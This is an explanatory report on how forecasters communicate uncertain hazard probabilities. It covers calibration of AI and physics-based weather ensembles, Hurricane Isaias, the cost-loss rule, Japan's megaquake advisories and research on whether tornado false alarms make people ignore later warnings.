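A reliability check does the same for every level of probability. Forecasters group past forecasts by probability and count how often the event followed in each group. If the system is well calibrated, that frequency roughly matches the forecast probability. The check needs many forecasts because a single 4% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

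The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) checks its own forecasters this way. They estimate the chance that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone, in steps of 10%. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated. When the seven-day forecasts gave a chance of 10% to 30%, cyclones formed more often than predicted, so people reassured by those low numbers slightly underestimated the risk.

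The best recent check of AI models on extremes concerns heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared Google's WeatherNext 2 (FGN) and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over all land areas in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. At a lead time of three days, records happened 1.48 times as often as ECMWF's ensemble implied, and between 0.94 and 0.97 times as often as the two AI systems implied, where 1 is perfect.

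As a rough correction, a raw 4% chance of record heat from the physics-based ensemble means about 6%, while a 4% chance from either AI system needs no change. Many weather services adjust the raw output statistically before using it. The adjustment that Wessel and colleagues tested overcorrected, giving a ratio of 0.72, so an adjusted forecast of 4% would mean about 3%.

There is no equivalent figure for the destructive storm in the example. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, all of them real storms that reached hurricane strength, so the test can't show how often a storm that appears in 2 of 50 members fails to occur. Developers also update AI models within months or even weeks, Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, so an agency may have a track record only for an older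 version unless someone reruns the new one on past storms.

### How the leading systems perform on extremes

AI models now lead at forecasting where a tropical cyclone will go. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that Chalumeau and colleagues could compare. Google DeepMind's track forecasts were also more accurate than the NHC's in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through September 6, 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

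ECMWF and NOAA also run AI ensembles, but there is less evidence on how these handle extremes. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports preliminary scores for one storm, Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026. The scores come from HurriLab, a weather company whose founder previously led the NHC's adoption of AI models.

| Test | Google DeepMind | ECMWF | NOAA |
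|---|---|---|---|
| Track, Atlantic, 2025 (Cangialosi and colleagues) | Slightly better than the NHC up to three days ahead | Physics-based: average up to three days ahead, strong at four and five | Physics-based: among the least accurate |
| Wind strength, Atlantic, 2025 (same report) | About level with the NHC | Physics-based: little or no skill | Physics-based: some skill, but not competitive |
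| Track of Isaias, 2026 (Lowry) | Best | AI second; physics-based far behind | AI third; physics-based far behind |

"Skill" here means improvement over a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behavior and the typical behavior of past storms, much as ETAS is the baseline for earthquake forecasts.

Wind strength remains harder to forecast. FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate peak winds in the 2025 storms, and Chalumeau and colleagues also found calibration errors in the ensembles. The training data are partly responsible, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Google later trained both models further on sharper data from ECMWF's daily operations, but this did not remove the bias.

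The most dangerous errors come when a storm strengthens suddenly. Forecasters call it rapid intensification when a storm's peak wind rises by at least 30 knots (about 35 mph) in a day. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts predicted more of these episodes than the models available to its forecasters did.

### Records and storms outside the training data

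An ensemble that shows no extreme heat can still be wrong. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast looked. For the two AI systems, the figures were 9% to 21%. But Wessel and colleagues took these temperatures from ECMWF's own gridded estimates, which smooth out local detail. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations instead, half of the records were hotter than every AI member, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. In those cases, some members may have forecast a smaller record, but none forecast a temperature as high as the station measured.

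Events stronger than any in the archive are a further problem because a model that learns from past weather has no examples of them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* They retrained FourCastNet after removing every Category 3, 4 and 5 storm from its data, then ran it on real Category 5 storms. The retrained model forecast these storms as much weaker than they were. Standard accuracy scores would not have revealed this, because the model forecast ordinary global weather as well as the version trained on all the data.

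They also trained versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin. These kept some ability to forecast Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from storms in other basins. A follow-up study found that Google's GraphCast forecast the extreme April 2024 rain in Dubai eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the highest in its training data for that region. The researchers attributed this to similar storms elsewhere in the data, and found no sign that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones.

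A later study by Zhang and colleagues compared AI and physics-based models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind around the world, and concluded that AI models underestimate records. Wessel and colleagues reply that the study mostly compared AI models trained to forecast the mean with a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model, which doesn't average out extremes. Grading forecasts only on the records that occurred also favors models that predict extremes too often, because it doesn't count false alarms.

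This reply is convincing for heat, where the AI ensembles did better on scores that also penalize false alarms. The ranking depends partly on which data the forecasts are scored against, though. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational data disagree about half the time on whether a record occurred, and the AI systems' lead was smaller against ERA5. Scoring against station data favored them again.

It also doesn't overturn the storm-removal experiment. A record for one place and month is often ordinary weather somewhere else, so an AI model can have plenty of examples to learn from. But Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out failures on a cyclone stronger than any on Earth since 1979. Until someone tests this, forecasters should treat an AI model's peak wind for an exceptional storm as a likely underestimate and check it against a regional hurricane model, which calculates the wind from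 physics in much finer detail than a global model. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, regional models forecast wind strength better than Google's AI model from about two and a half days ahead.

### Hurricane Isaias

In early October 2026, as Isaias crossed the Gulf toward the United States, the physics-based models tended to forecast a weaker, slower storm that would make landfall near Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models tended to forecast a stronger, faster one farther east, in Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

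On the morning of October 7, the NHC moved its forecast track east, though not as far as Google's. According to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), the eastern forecasts of a stronger, faster storm led the NHC to issue coastal watches, and it was issuing warnings by that night. The NHC aims to issue warnings about 36 hours before dangerous winds or storm surge arrive, so forecasters might have waited if they had trusted the slower models.

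The National Hurricane Center explained its reasoning in *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), issued at 4 a.m. on October 8, about 40 hours before landfall. It described the split between the models and said it was leaning on Google DeepMind's ensemble mean and on a weighted blend of several models. It called these two "our best performing track guidance this year." In its key messages for the public, the center left out the disagreement, described the expected surge, wind and rain, and told residents to evacuate if local officials said so. The hurricane warning ran from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, well into the Florida Panhandle, and the storm surge warning reached west to the mouth of the Mississippi River.

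Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of October 9 with winds of 105 mph. The positions in the October 8 forecast put landfall in Alabama, about 65 miles too far west, but only about an hour too late. Destin was still well inside the warning area. Lowry reports that the physics-based ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA were too far west and at least a day too late, while Google's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours three days ahead. The storm killed at least four people and cut power to 900,000 customers, according to the Associated Press' *Hurricane Isaias kills at least 4, knocks out power to 900,000* (2026).

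Google's model was less accurate on intensity. Lanza (2026), in *Isaias clinging to major hurricane intensity approaching the Gulf Coast*, reported that the NHC had forecast a peak of 110 mph and that winds were 115 mph a few hours before landfall. The center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that the NHC's blended forecast had beaten Google's on intensity. Forecasters did well to give the AI model extra weight on the track without adopting its whole forecast.

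### Reporting an outlier

The NHC chose between the two groups of models based on their track records rather than the number of models in each. Most AI models learn from ERA5, and many also start from ECMWF's estimate of current conditions, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent models. The same is true of earthquake models that share a catalog.

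A model that disagrees with the others can also be wrong. Before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, NOAA's main physics-based model kept forecasting that the storm would turn out to sea. The model's average five-day track error was over 500 miles, according to Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025*. The National Hurricane Center's track forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to NOAA.

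Anyone who reports an outlier should therefore give its probability, the model's record on similar events, and whether other models agree. Agreement can change the probability a great deal. In the earlier example, 48 of 600 past forecasts came true, or 8%. Suppose another kind of model also showed the storm in 150 of those cases, and the storm arrived in 36 of them. The chance of a storm is then 24% when both models show it, but about 3% (12 of 450) when only the first does. A notice about a lone outlier could read: "Two of this model's 50 forecasts show a destructive storm on Friday. No other model shows it. In similar cases, a storm has followed about 3% of the time."

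A forecast that shows no storm needs the same treatment. If none of 50 forecasts shows a storm, readers will mistake that count for a probability of zero. The forecaster should add how often a destructive storm has followed such a forecast, or say that the risk is unknown if the record is too short to tell.

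## When does an uncertain finding justify telling the public?

A destructive storm with a 3% chance of arriving on Friday, or a large earthquake with a 0.5% chance of striking this week, probably won't happen. Some precautions still make sense, depending on what they cost and how much harm they would prevent. Economists and weather forecasters compare that cost and harm using a simple formula called the cost-loss rule.

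### The cost-loss rule

Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of a protective action, and L the loss that the action would prevent if the event happened. Someone who acts pays C every time. Someone who doesn't act loses L, but only when the event happens, so the average loss is p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when C < p × L, or

p > C/L

L includes only the losses that the action can prevent. Evacuating a city before an earthquake saves lives but not buildings, so L excludes the value of the buildings. C includes all the harm the action causes, such as lost wages, worry and road accidents.

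In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) proposed combining eruption probabilities with cost-benefit analysis in this way for Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, two volcanoes near Naples. The formula also fits the division of work that Thomas Jordan's commission wanted after L'Aquila, in which scientists estimate p and the civil authority or the resident supplies C and L.

### One probability, four answers

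Suppose a swarm has raised the chance of a large earthquake this week from the usual 0.005% to 0.5%. An action is then worth taking if the loss it would prevent in that earthquake is more than 200 times its cost. The figures below are invented, with each prevented death valued at $5 million.

| Action for one week | Cost (C) | Loss prevented (L) | C/L | Average saving at 0.5% | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
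| Check a household's emergency kit | $5 | $2,000 | 0.25% | $10 | Yes |
| One person sleeps away from a weak building | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% | $250 | Yes, narrowly |
| One person sleeps away from a sound building | $200 | $5,000 | 4% | $25 | No |
| Evacuate a city of 70,000 | $70 million | $1.5 billion | 4.7% | $7.5 million | No |

The $50,000 figure for the weak building is based on a large earthquake that week having a 1% chance of killing the person in bed. (The earthquake might have a one-in-three chance of coming at night and, if it did, a 3% chance of killing the sleeper.) In the sound building, the chance of death is one-tenth as high. The city is about the size of L'Aquila, evacuation costs $1,000 per resident, and the earthquake would kill 300 people.

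An official who has to choose between "alarm" and "no alarm" must give the same answer for all four rows. An alarm would empty the city at an average cost of about $47 million per death prevented. Without an alarm, people would keep sleeping in the weak buildings, as many did at L'Aquila.

The main harm of a public notice is the worry and disruption it causes. Publishing one makes sense if enough people would respond by taking precautions that are worthwhile at the stated probability. Officials can't judge this for each household because they don't know, for example, whose walls are cracked or who could stay with a relative. A notice that gives the probability lets households decide for themselves.

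### What the cost-benefit studies found

*Are short-term evacuations warranted?* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) examined whether evacuating L'Aquila would have been justified. As Gulia (2016) summarizes the result, the rise in probability during a foreshock sequence was clearly detectable but too small to justify evacuating. A 2009 abstract by van Stiphout and colleagues, *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions*, estimated a 2% to 5% chance that a moderate earthquake leads to one at least as large. Most of those later earthquakes would also be moderate and would kill few people or none. The estimate therefore can't be compared directly with the 4.7% that would justify evacuation in the example, because p in the rule has to be the probability of the event that causes the loss L.

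An unnecessary earthquake early warning, by contrast, causes little disruption, because ducking under a desk takes only a few seconds. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated 10 million earthquakes across California. Their hypothetical warning system had exact data on each earthquake's size and position, and predicted the shaking with a standard formula, without machine learning. The predictions were still often wrong, because the shaking at a given place typically differs from the formula's estimate by up to a factor of two.

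The table shows three alert policies for a user who suffers damage when the shaking exceeds 20% of the force of gravity. The last two columns use the study's formula to calculate the share of preventable losses that the alerts avoid, after subtracting what the user spends on acting on them.

| Alert when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | Alerts that are false | Losses saved if L is 100 times C | Losses saved if L is twice C |
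|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | −49% |

Sending an alert only when the predicted shaking reaches the level that causes damage (the 50% row) misses 72% of damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and a few of them shake a particular place much harder than expected, so most damaging shaking comes from earthquakes for which the system predicted shaking below that level.

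For a person who only has to duck, the 10% policy is far better even though seven in ten alerts are false. With a 5% threshold, 79% of alerts are false and the person avoids 80% of the losses. The cost-loss rule would put this person's threshold at 1%, lower than any threshold in the study. But someone whose precaution costs half as much as the damage would lose money by following the 10% policy. Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning suits nuclear power plants, because an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

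In the simulation, every alert followed a real earthquake, and a false alert meant only that the shaking stayed below the damaging level. According to Lin (2019), in *Earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms but it's still worth it*, a place in California can expect light shaking from about two earthquakes a decade, and a system that reliably catches both will send about four false alerts in the same period. Real systems do worse because they make errors in estimating magnitude and position.

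People can injure themselves even in a few seconds of protective action. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off*, a study of Israel's earthquake warning system, Truaa, estimated these injuries from records of people who hurt themselves during missile attacks without being hit, and combined this with the uncertainty in Truaa's early estimates. Fast alerts cause some injuries when the earthquake turns out to be harmless, but alerts that wait for more certainty come too late to prevent others. The researchers found that fast alerts lead to much less injury than waiting, and suggested considering a lower magnitude threshold. People who answered their questionnaire after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye also preferred fast, uncertain alerts.

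Missile sirens are an imperfect stand-in for earthquake alerts, because Israelis have practiced running to shelters for years, whereas a Californian getting a first phone alert might do something more dangerous, or nothing. But the study does estimate the harm from an alert, which others treat as nearly harmless, and this matters for alerts sent over long distances. When the Chengdu institute alerted the whole of China, people 1,000 kilometers away could still trip on the stairs, but there was almost no damage for them to avoid, so L was near zero and no probability, however high, would have justified alerting them.

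### Where the rule runs into trouble

Applying the rule requires a probability, and scientists may not agree on one for a new anomaly. For a single decision, only the average of their estimates matters. If two equally credible models put the chance at 0.1% and 0.9%, the best choice is the same as for a firm 0.5%. Often the disagreement doesn't change the decision. The estimates for L'Aquila range from about 0.5% to 2%, and all give the same four answers in the first table. A disagreement matters when an action's C/L falls between the estimates, as it would for the weak building if one model gave 0.1% and another 2%. If better data will arrive by tomorrow, it can make sense to take the cheap precautions tonight and postpone the decision on the expensive ones.

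A harder problem is that the rule adds up costs and benefits without considering who bears the costs and who benefits. A warning that might save a hotel's guests from drowning can cost the owner a week of bookings, and a day laborer loses more income by leaving town than someone on a salary does. An action can benefit a city as a whole and still ruin some of the people in it. A voluntary notice reduces this problem, since households mostly weigh their own costs against their own safety, but it doesn't help the hotel owner. A government can help by compensating businesses that lose money.

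The calculation already accounts for repeated false alarms. At 0.5%, about 199 of every 200 notices will not be followed by a large earthquake. The person in the weak building would spend $40,000 on 200 weeks away and avoid an average loss of $50,000. But this assumes that every week away costs the same and that people respond to the two-hundredth notice as they did to the first. The L'Aquila swarm had lasted for months, and few relatives would host someone for that long. Experiments and surveys can test whether false alarms make people less likely to respond, and the answer changes L.

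Then there is the official who has to sign the notice. Suppose the public blames this official by an amount M for a miss and F for a false alarm. To keep the expected blame as low as possible, the official should warn when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which gives

p > F/(F + M)

If both errors bring equal blame, the official will wait for a probability of 50%, about ten times the threshold for evacuation in the example. If a miss brings 999 times as much blame, the official will warn at 0.1%, which is too low to justify any of the four actions. C and L don't appear in the formula. US tornado forecasters may have been responding to such pressures when they began issuing fewer warnings around 2012. The best protection is to set the thresholds in advance, as Jordan's commission recommended, so that an official can defend a decision by pointing to a rule adopted before anyone knew the outcome.

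### Graded notices in California

A graded notice is a public message below the level of a full warning. It states a probability or trigger and suggests modest actions. California tried an early version at Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had recurred every couple of decades. In 1985 the USGS forecast that the next one would almost certainly come before 1993, and it installed many instruments there. Scientists agreed beforehand on alert levels from D up to A, each with a range of probabilities and a list of people to notify. At the lower levels, they informed one another and the state. Level A meant a chance of at least 37% within 72 hours, which was enough for the state to warn the public.

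A magnitude 4.7 shock in October 1992 set off a level A alert. The state warned residents, and no larger earthquake came. The expected magnitude 6 earthquake struck in September 2004, with no alert in force and no clear precursor. The alert system itself had worked, since everyone knew what each level meant and what to do about it, but it relied on a usable sign appearing before the earthquake.

Later statements about swarms near the fault gave much smaller probabilities. In September 2016, more than 200 small earthquakes struck beneath the Salton Sea, close to the southern end of the San Andreas Fault. The USGS put the chance of a magnitude 7 or greater earthquake on that part of the fault in the next week at between 0.03% and 1%, compared with about 0.02% in an ordinary week. The state passed this on as an advisory, and nobody evacuated Southern California. In an example of the table's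 second row, the city of San Bernardino closed its city hall for a couple of days because engineers had long considered the building weak.

In Bergeron (2011), *Seismologists' trial in Italy highlights need for routine earthquake forecasting, geophysicist says*, Greg Beroza of Stanford University suggested other modest actions. A major earthquake hits the San Francisco Bay Area about once every 30 years, so the chance on any given day is about 0.01%. If that chance rose fivefold, he said, cities could park fire trucks outdoors so that a damaged station would not trap them, and could temporarily keep hazardous cargo off vulnerable bridges. At 0.05% a day, an action is worthwhile only if it would prevent a loss at least 2,000 times its cost, which moving a fire truck outdoors might well do.

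### Japan's Nankai Trough system

Japan applies the same logic in two national notices, one for the Nankai Trough in the southwest and one for the northern Pacific coast. Two days before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck nearby. After the disaster, researchers collected cases from around the world in which an earthquake of about magnitude 7 led to one of magnitude 8 or more within seven days. The disaster researcher Shinya Yasumoto of the University of Tokyo traces both notices to this work. They depend on measured magnitudes and expert review, not on machine learning.

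The Nankai Trough is an 800-kilometer undersea zone that has repeatedly produced earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more. The procedure for it has three steps:

1. An earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more in the monitored area, or unusual slow slip between the plates, leads the JMA to announce that it is investigating.
2. A panel of scientists meets to judge whether the event could be connected to a larger earthquake.
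3. The agency then issues a warning, issues a lower-level advisory or announces that the investigation is over, as a guide for residents from Hamamatsu City explains.

*When Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information is issued*, a Safety tips page for foreign visitors, says that people don't have to take any specific action during the first step, but should stay alert for updates and start preparing. The advisory normally follows a magnitude 7 earthquake in the expected rupture zone. The warning is for something like a magnitude 8 on part of the plate boundary, and people who could not outrun a tsunami would then leave for a week.

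The agency used the advisory for the first time on August 8, 2024. At 4:42 p.m. a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Miyazaki, in the far southwest. The agency announced its investigation at 5:00, the panel met at 5:30 and the advisory came out at 7:15, according to a Cabinet Office timeline. The government asked people to check their preparations and carry on with daily life, and the prime minister canceled a trip to Central Asia. The special call for caution ended on August 15, after the one week that the government had set in advance.

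The advisory gave most people no number they could use. The Associated Press reported that the JMA put the chance of a magnitude 8 or 9 within 30 years at 70% to 80%, and called it only "higher than normal" after the earthquake. Spread evenly over the 30 years, that is about one in 1,000 each week. Worldwide, roughly one in several hundred earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more leads to a nearby one of magnitude 8 or more within a week. The agency could have said that the weekly chance had risen from about one in 1,000 to perhaps one in 200 or 300. A family deciding whether to cancel a beach holiday might have found this more useful than "higher than normal" next to "70% to 80%."

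### How people responded, and what it cost

Yasumoto's team surveyed 9,400 people across all 47 prefectures between August 9 and 11, and about 80% had seen or heard the Nankai Trough advisory. But in *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, Ohtani and Hayashi found from an internet survey that the advisory had little effect on preparedness and that 25% of people took no action.

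Local governments responded in different ways. Of 571 municipalities in a Cabinet Office survey, 463 confirmed they could reach their staff, 311 checked their emergency stocks, 37 canceled or postponed events, 30 opened shelters and five issued evacuation notices. More than 80% had known of the system beforehand, but only about 20% said they had known it well. Naoshi Hirata, the seismologist who chaired the expert panel, later wrote that misunderstanding of the notice had caused some confusion.

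The most visible cost was to tourism. The advisory fell in the Obon holiday, a peak travel season, and some towns closed their beaches. In Kochi prefecture, at least 9,400 people canceled hotel bookings for August 9 to 18, a loss of about 140 million yen ($948,000), according to a hotel union cited in the AFP report *Thousands cancel trips in Japan after megaquake alert*. That is around $100 per guest. The advisory's national cost would be higher because other regions lost visitors too, though some of Kochi's guests will have spent the money elsewhere in Japan. Canceling made more sense for guests booked on a flat beach, far from any tall building, than for those on high ground, who gave up a holiday for very little extra safety.

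Some seismologists doubted that the earthquake had made a giant one much more likely. In *Japan's magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning*, Toda, Stein and Sevilgen (2024) pointed out that the earthquake struck a zone where shocks of about magnitude 7 recur about every 30 years, probably without setting off anything larger. It was also probably too far from the areas that ruptured historically to have pushed them much closer to failure. If they are right, the worldwide average overstates the risk for this place.

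A fixed trigger can't take such arguments into account, but it let the panel finish in less than two hours, and no official had to choose between alarming the country and reassuring it. A panel free to weigh the local geology would sometimes be more accurate, but it would also face the same pressure as the experts at L'Aquila.

### The "investigating" stage

Announcing an investigation allows the JMA to report an anomaly within minutes without claiming to know what it means. If the investigation finds no reason for an advisory, the agency has no warning to retract. On January 13, 2025, another earthquake struck the same area, and the agency opened an investigation after an early estimate put the magnitude at 6.9. The Japan Times (2025) reported a final magnitude of 6.7, and the agency issued no advisory.

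However, this stage delays specific advice while the risk of a larger earthquake is highest. That risk falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the first earthquake, so it is about half as high after two hours as after one. In August 2024, the government gave its specific advice more than two and a half hours after the earthquake, when the period of highest risk had passed. Officials could include the easiest precautions, such as finding one's shoes and the route to high ground, in the first announcement. These take so little effort that they would be worthwhile even if most investigations led to no further advice.

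The one-week limit is also more a social choice than a scientific one. By the same decay, the risk on the eighth day is only about an eighth lower than on the seventh. Ending an advisory without comment could therefore falsely reassure people. The minister who ended the 2024 advisory tried to prevent this by telling people to "be ready for a mega earthquake" (translation from Tokyo Metropolitan Government, 2024).

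After reviewing the episode, the Cabinet Office decided in December 2024 that next time it would promptly hold a joint press conference with the JMA and use diagrams to show how the advice differs from everyday precautions. Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the government was also planning to expand its guidelines for residents and companies.

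### The northern advisories of 2025 and 2026

Japan's other notice covers a possible larger earthquake off Hokkaido and the Sanriku coast. The JMA introduced it in December 2022 and first issued it after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori in December 2025. The earthquake struck at 11:15 p.m. on December 8 and the advisory followed at 2:00 a.m., according to the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. It covered 182 municipalities. Officials said the advisory was not a prediction, and this time they gave a probability, only about 1%, of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake, AP (2025) reported.

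No such earthquake came. When the week ended, a Cabinet Office official said people had generally accepted the advisory calmly, according to Adnkronos' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025). This is an official's impression of his own government's notice, not a survey. It is consistent with the idea that a stated probability causes less confusion than "higher than normal," but the season may explain the difference just as well, since few people take beach holidays in northern Japan in December.

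The agency issued the second advisory at 7:30 p.m. on April 20, 2026, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off Sanriku at 4:52 p.m. It again covered 182 municipalities. CP24's *Japan warns of slightly increased risk of mega quake* (2026) reported that officials put the chance of a megaquake in the following week at 1%, compared with 0.1% in normal times. The prime minister asked residents to confirm their shelters and evacuation routes and to check their emergency food and grab bags. The Cabinet Office also advised them to keep cash, identification and medicines with them at all times, according to Nippon.com's *Earthquake Advisory* (2026). Jiji Press reported that the government lifted the advisory on April 27 but still asked people to prepare for a possible megaquake.

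These instructions suit a probability of 1%. At that probability, an action is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than 100 times the burden it imposes. Carrying one's medicines for a week easily meets that test on a coast where a tsunami could arrive within half an hour. Closing schools and factories in 182 municipalities would be much harder to justify, and officials told people to continue their daily lives.

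Two advisories without a megaquake are almost no evidence for or against the 1% figure. If it is exactly right, two advisories in a row will pass without a megaquake 98% of the time, and ten in a row 90% of the time. Japan will need many decades of advisories before anyone can check the figure against the country's own record.

### Should preparedness rise and fall with the forecast?

In 2014 the Canadian seismologists Kelin Wang and Garry Rogers objected to this approach. They argued that preparedness should not fluctuate from day to day or week to week, because strong buildings and trained residents protect a city whatever the short-term probability of an earthquake.

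The cost-loss rule supports much of this. In the worked example, an ordinary week carries a 0.005% chance of a large earthquake, which adds up to about 0.26% over a year. If checking the emergency kit keeps it in order for a year, the check is just worth its cost even without a swarm. Strengthening the weak building is easier to justify, because the chance of a large earthquake over 50 years is about 12%. If ten people live there, and strengthening it would prevent a loss of $50,000 for each, the work is worth up to about $60,000 even if no one has detected an anomaly. People who prepared only after a notice would also be unready for the many strong earthquakes that have no foreshocks.

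Jordan and three colleagues from Italy, the United States and New Zealand replied to such criticisms in an editorial that same year. According to the Seismological Society of America's summary, *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (2014), they argued that people deserve all the information seismology can provide because the probability of an earthquake can change so much. They thought critics who feared panic or fatigue underestimated the public's ability to recognize authoritative sources and make sensible decisions. They concluded that although uncertain forecasts are difficult to explain, "not communicating is hardly an option."

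The L'Aquila case supports this last point, since official silence there would have left the subject to Giampaolo Giuliani and his radon predictions. Forecasting also doesn't have to compete with strengthening buildings, and the editorial presented it as one part of a larger system. A resident of a weak building can't strengthen it during a swarm but can sleep somewhere else.

The defenders have less support for their suggestion that forecasts already help people decide well. In *Decision support system for community earthquake drills*, Azarbakht and Douglas (2022) call short-term forecasting the best available approach but note that researchers have no comprehensive framework for making decisions with such low probabilities. The 2024 surveys in Japan also provide little evidence that a notice leads many people to prepare. Paying for better forecasts with money a city had set aside to strengthen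 its school buildings would be a poor use of that money.

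## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

The calculation for the person in the weak building assumed that people respond to the two-hundredth notice as they did to the first. If they don't, each false alarm also makes later notices less useful. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect, after Aesop's fable. For it to happen, people have to notice that a warning was false, trust its source less as a result, and do less to protect themselves the next time.

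Researchers usually study this question using US tornado warnings, which human forecasters at the National Weather Service issue. About three in four of these warnings are false alarms, so people in tornado-prone areas have experienced many that could make them trust the next warning less.

### Deaths where false alarms are common

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for this effect in the casualty records of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They used regression, a statistical method, to hold other factors constant and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in this ratio, roughly how far a typical area is from the average, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

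These effects are large, and they held up when Simmons and Sutter changed the areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. But casualty records don't show whether victims heard the warning or ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the regression left out. For example, if storms in a hilly region are hard to read on radar and few houses there have basements, false alarms and deaths could both be common without one causing the other.

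### What people remember doing

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues phoned 804 residents of 17 US counties within a month of a tornado or tornado warning there between 2008 and 2010, and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio, the odds of taking any protective action fell by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by about 39%. If half of a group would otherwise have acted, an 18% drop in the odds means that about 45% would act.

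Yet the residents had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, where 1 meant "never," although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. Once the regression controlled for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict people's ratings, and the ratings did not predict what people did. This is a problem for the cry wolf hypothesis, because people are unlikely to lose trust in warnings over false alarms they haven't noticed. Perhaps false alarms affect people even when they can't estimate how common they are.

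Respondents also meant different things by "false alarm". About 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, which a few called a lie. Another 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction.

The finding about behavior is weak because everyone in a county shares the same false alarm ratio. The 804 interviews therefore cover at most 17 different values, and any other difference between the counties could explain the result. Only 11% of the households took part, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with about 13% of the counties' residents. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution. In the same regression, having a family emergency plan made about as much difference to whether people acted as a 38-point difference in the false alarm ratio.

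For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people online in 12 southeastern states, where most US tornado deaths have occurred. Participants guessed, on average, that 39% of local warnings were false, but the true average for their counties was about 87%. Around 30% lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. As in the earlier study, people's guesses did not correlate with the true false alarm ratios. Unlike in that study, the true ratios did not predict who had taken action.

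Lim and colleagues' results are consistent with anything from a 6% fall to a 15% rise in the odds of acting for a ten-point increase in the ratio. That range excludes the 18% fall in the earlier study, so a small sample doesn't explain the conflict.

People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, and so were people who thought the warnings were accurate. These two beliefs should be nearly opposite, but the answers were almost uncorrelated, so some participants may have given high numbers to every question. Acting on warnings could also make people think false alarms are more common, since someone who has taken shelter from a tornado that never came will remember it. Lim and colleagues note that a 2017 survey by Jauernic and van den Broeke found instead that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

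Lim and colleagues asked participants why they had not acted on a past warning. 1,341 said they had not believed the storm was a threat, 868 said past experience suggested they were safe, and only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. Participants reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, but no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, though 38% said they would second-guess the next warning.

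In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who think the warning system makes many errors trust the National Weather Service less, and that people who trust it less are less likely to say they would respond to a hypothetical warning. A conference abstract with the same title, by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2013), describes an online survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. The findings support the later steps of the hypothesis only weakly, because people who already trust the service may remember it as more accurate than it was, and people who say they would take shelter may not do so.

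### Why the tornado studies disagree

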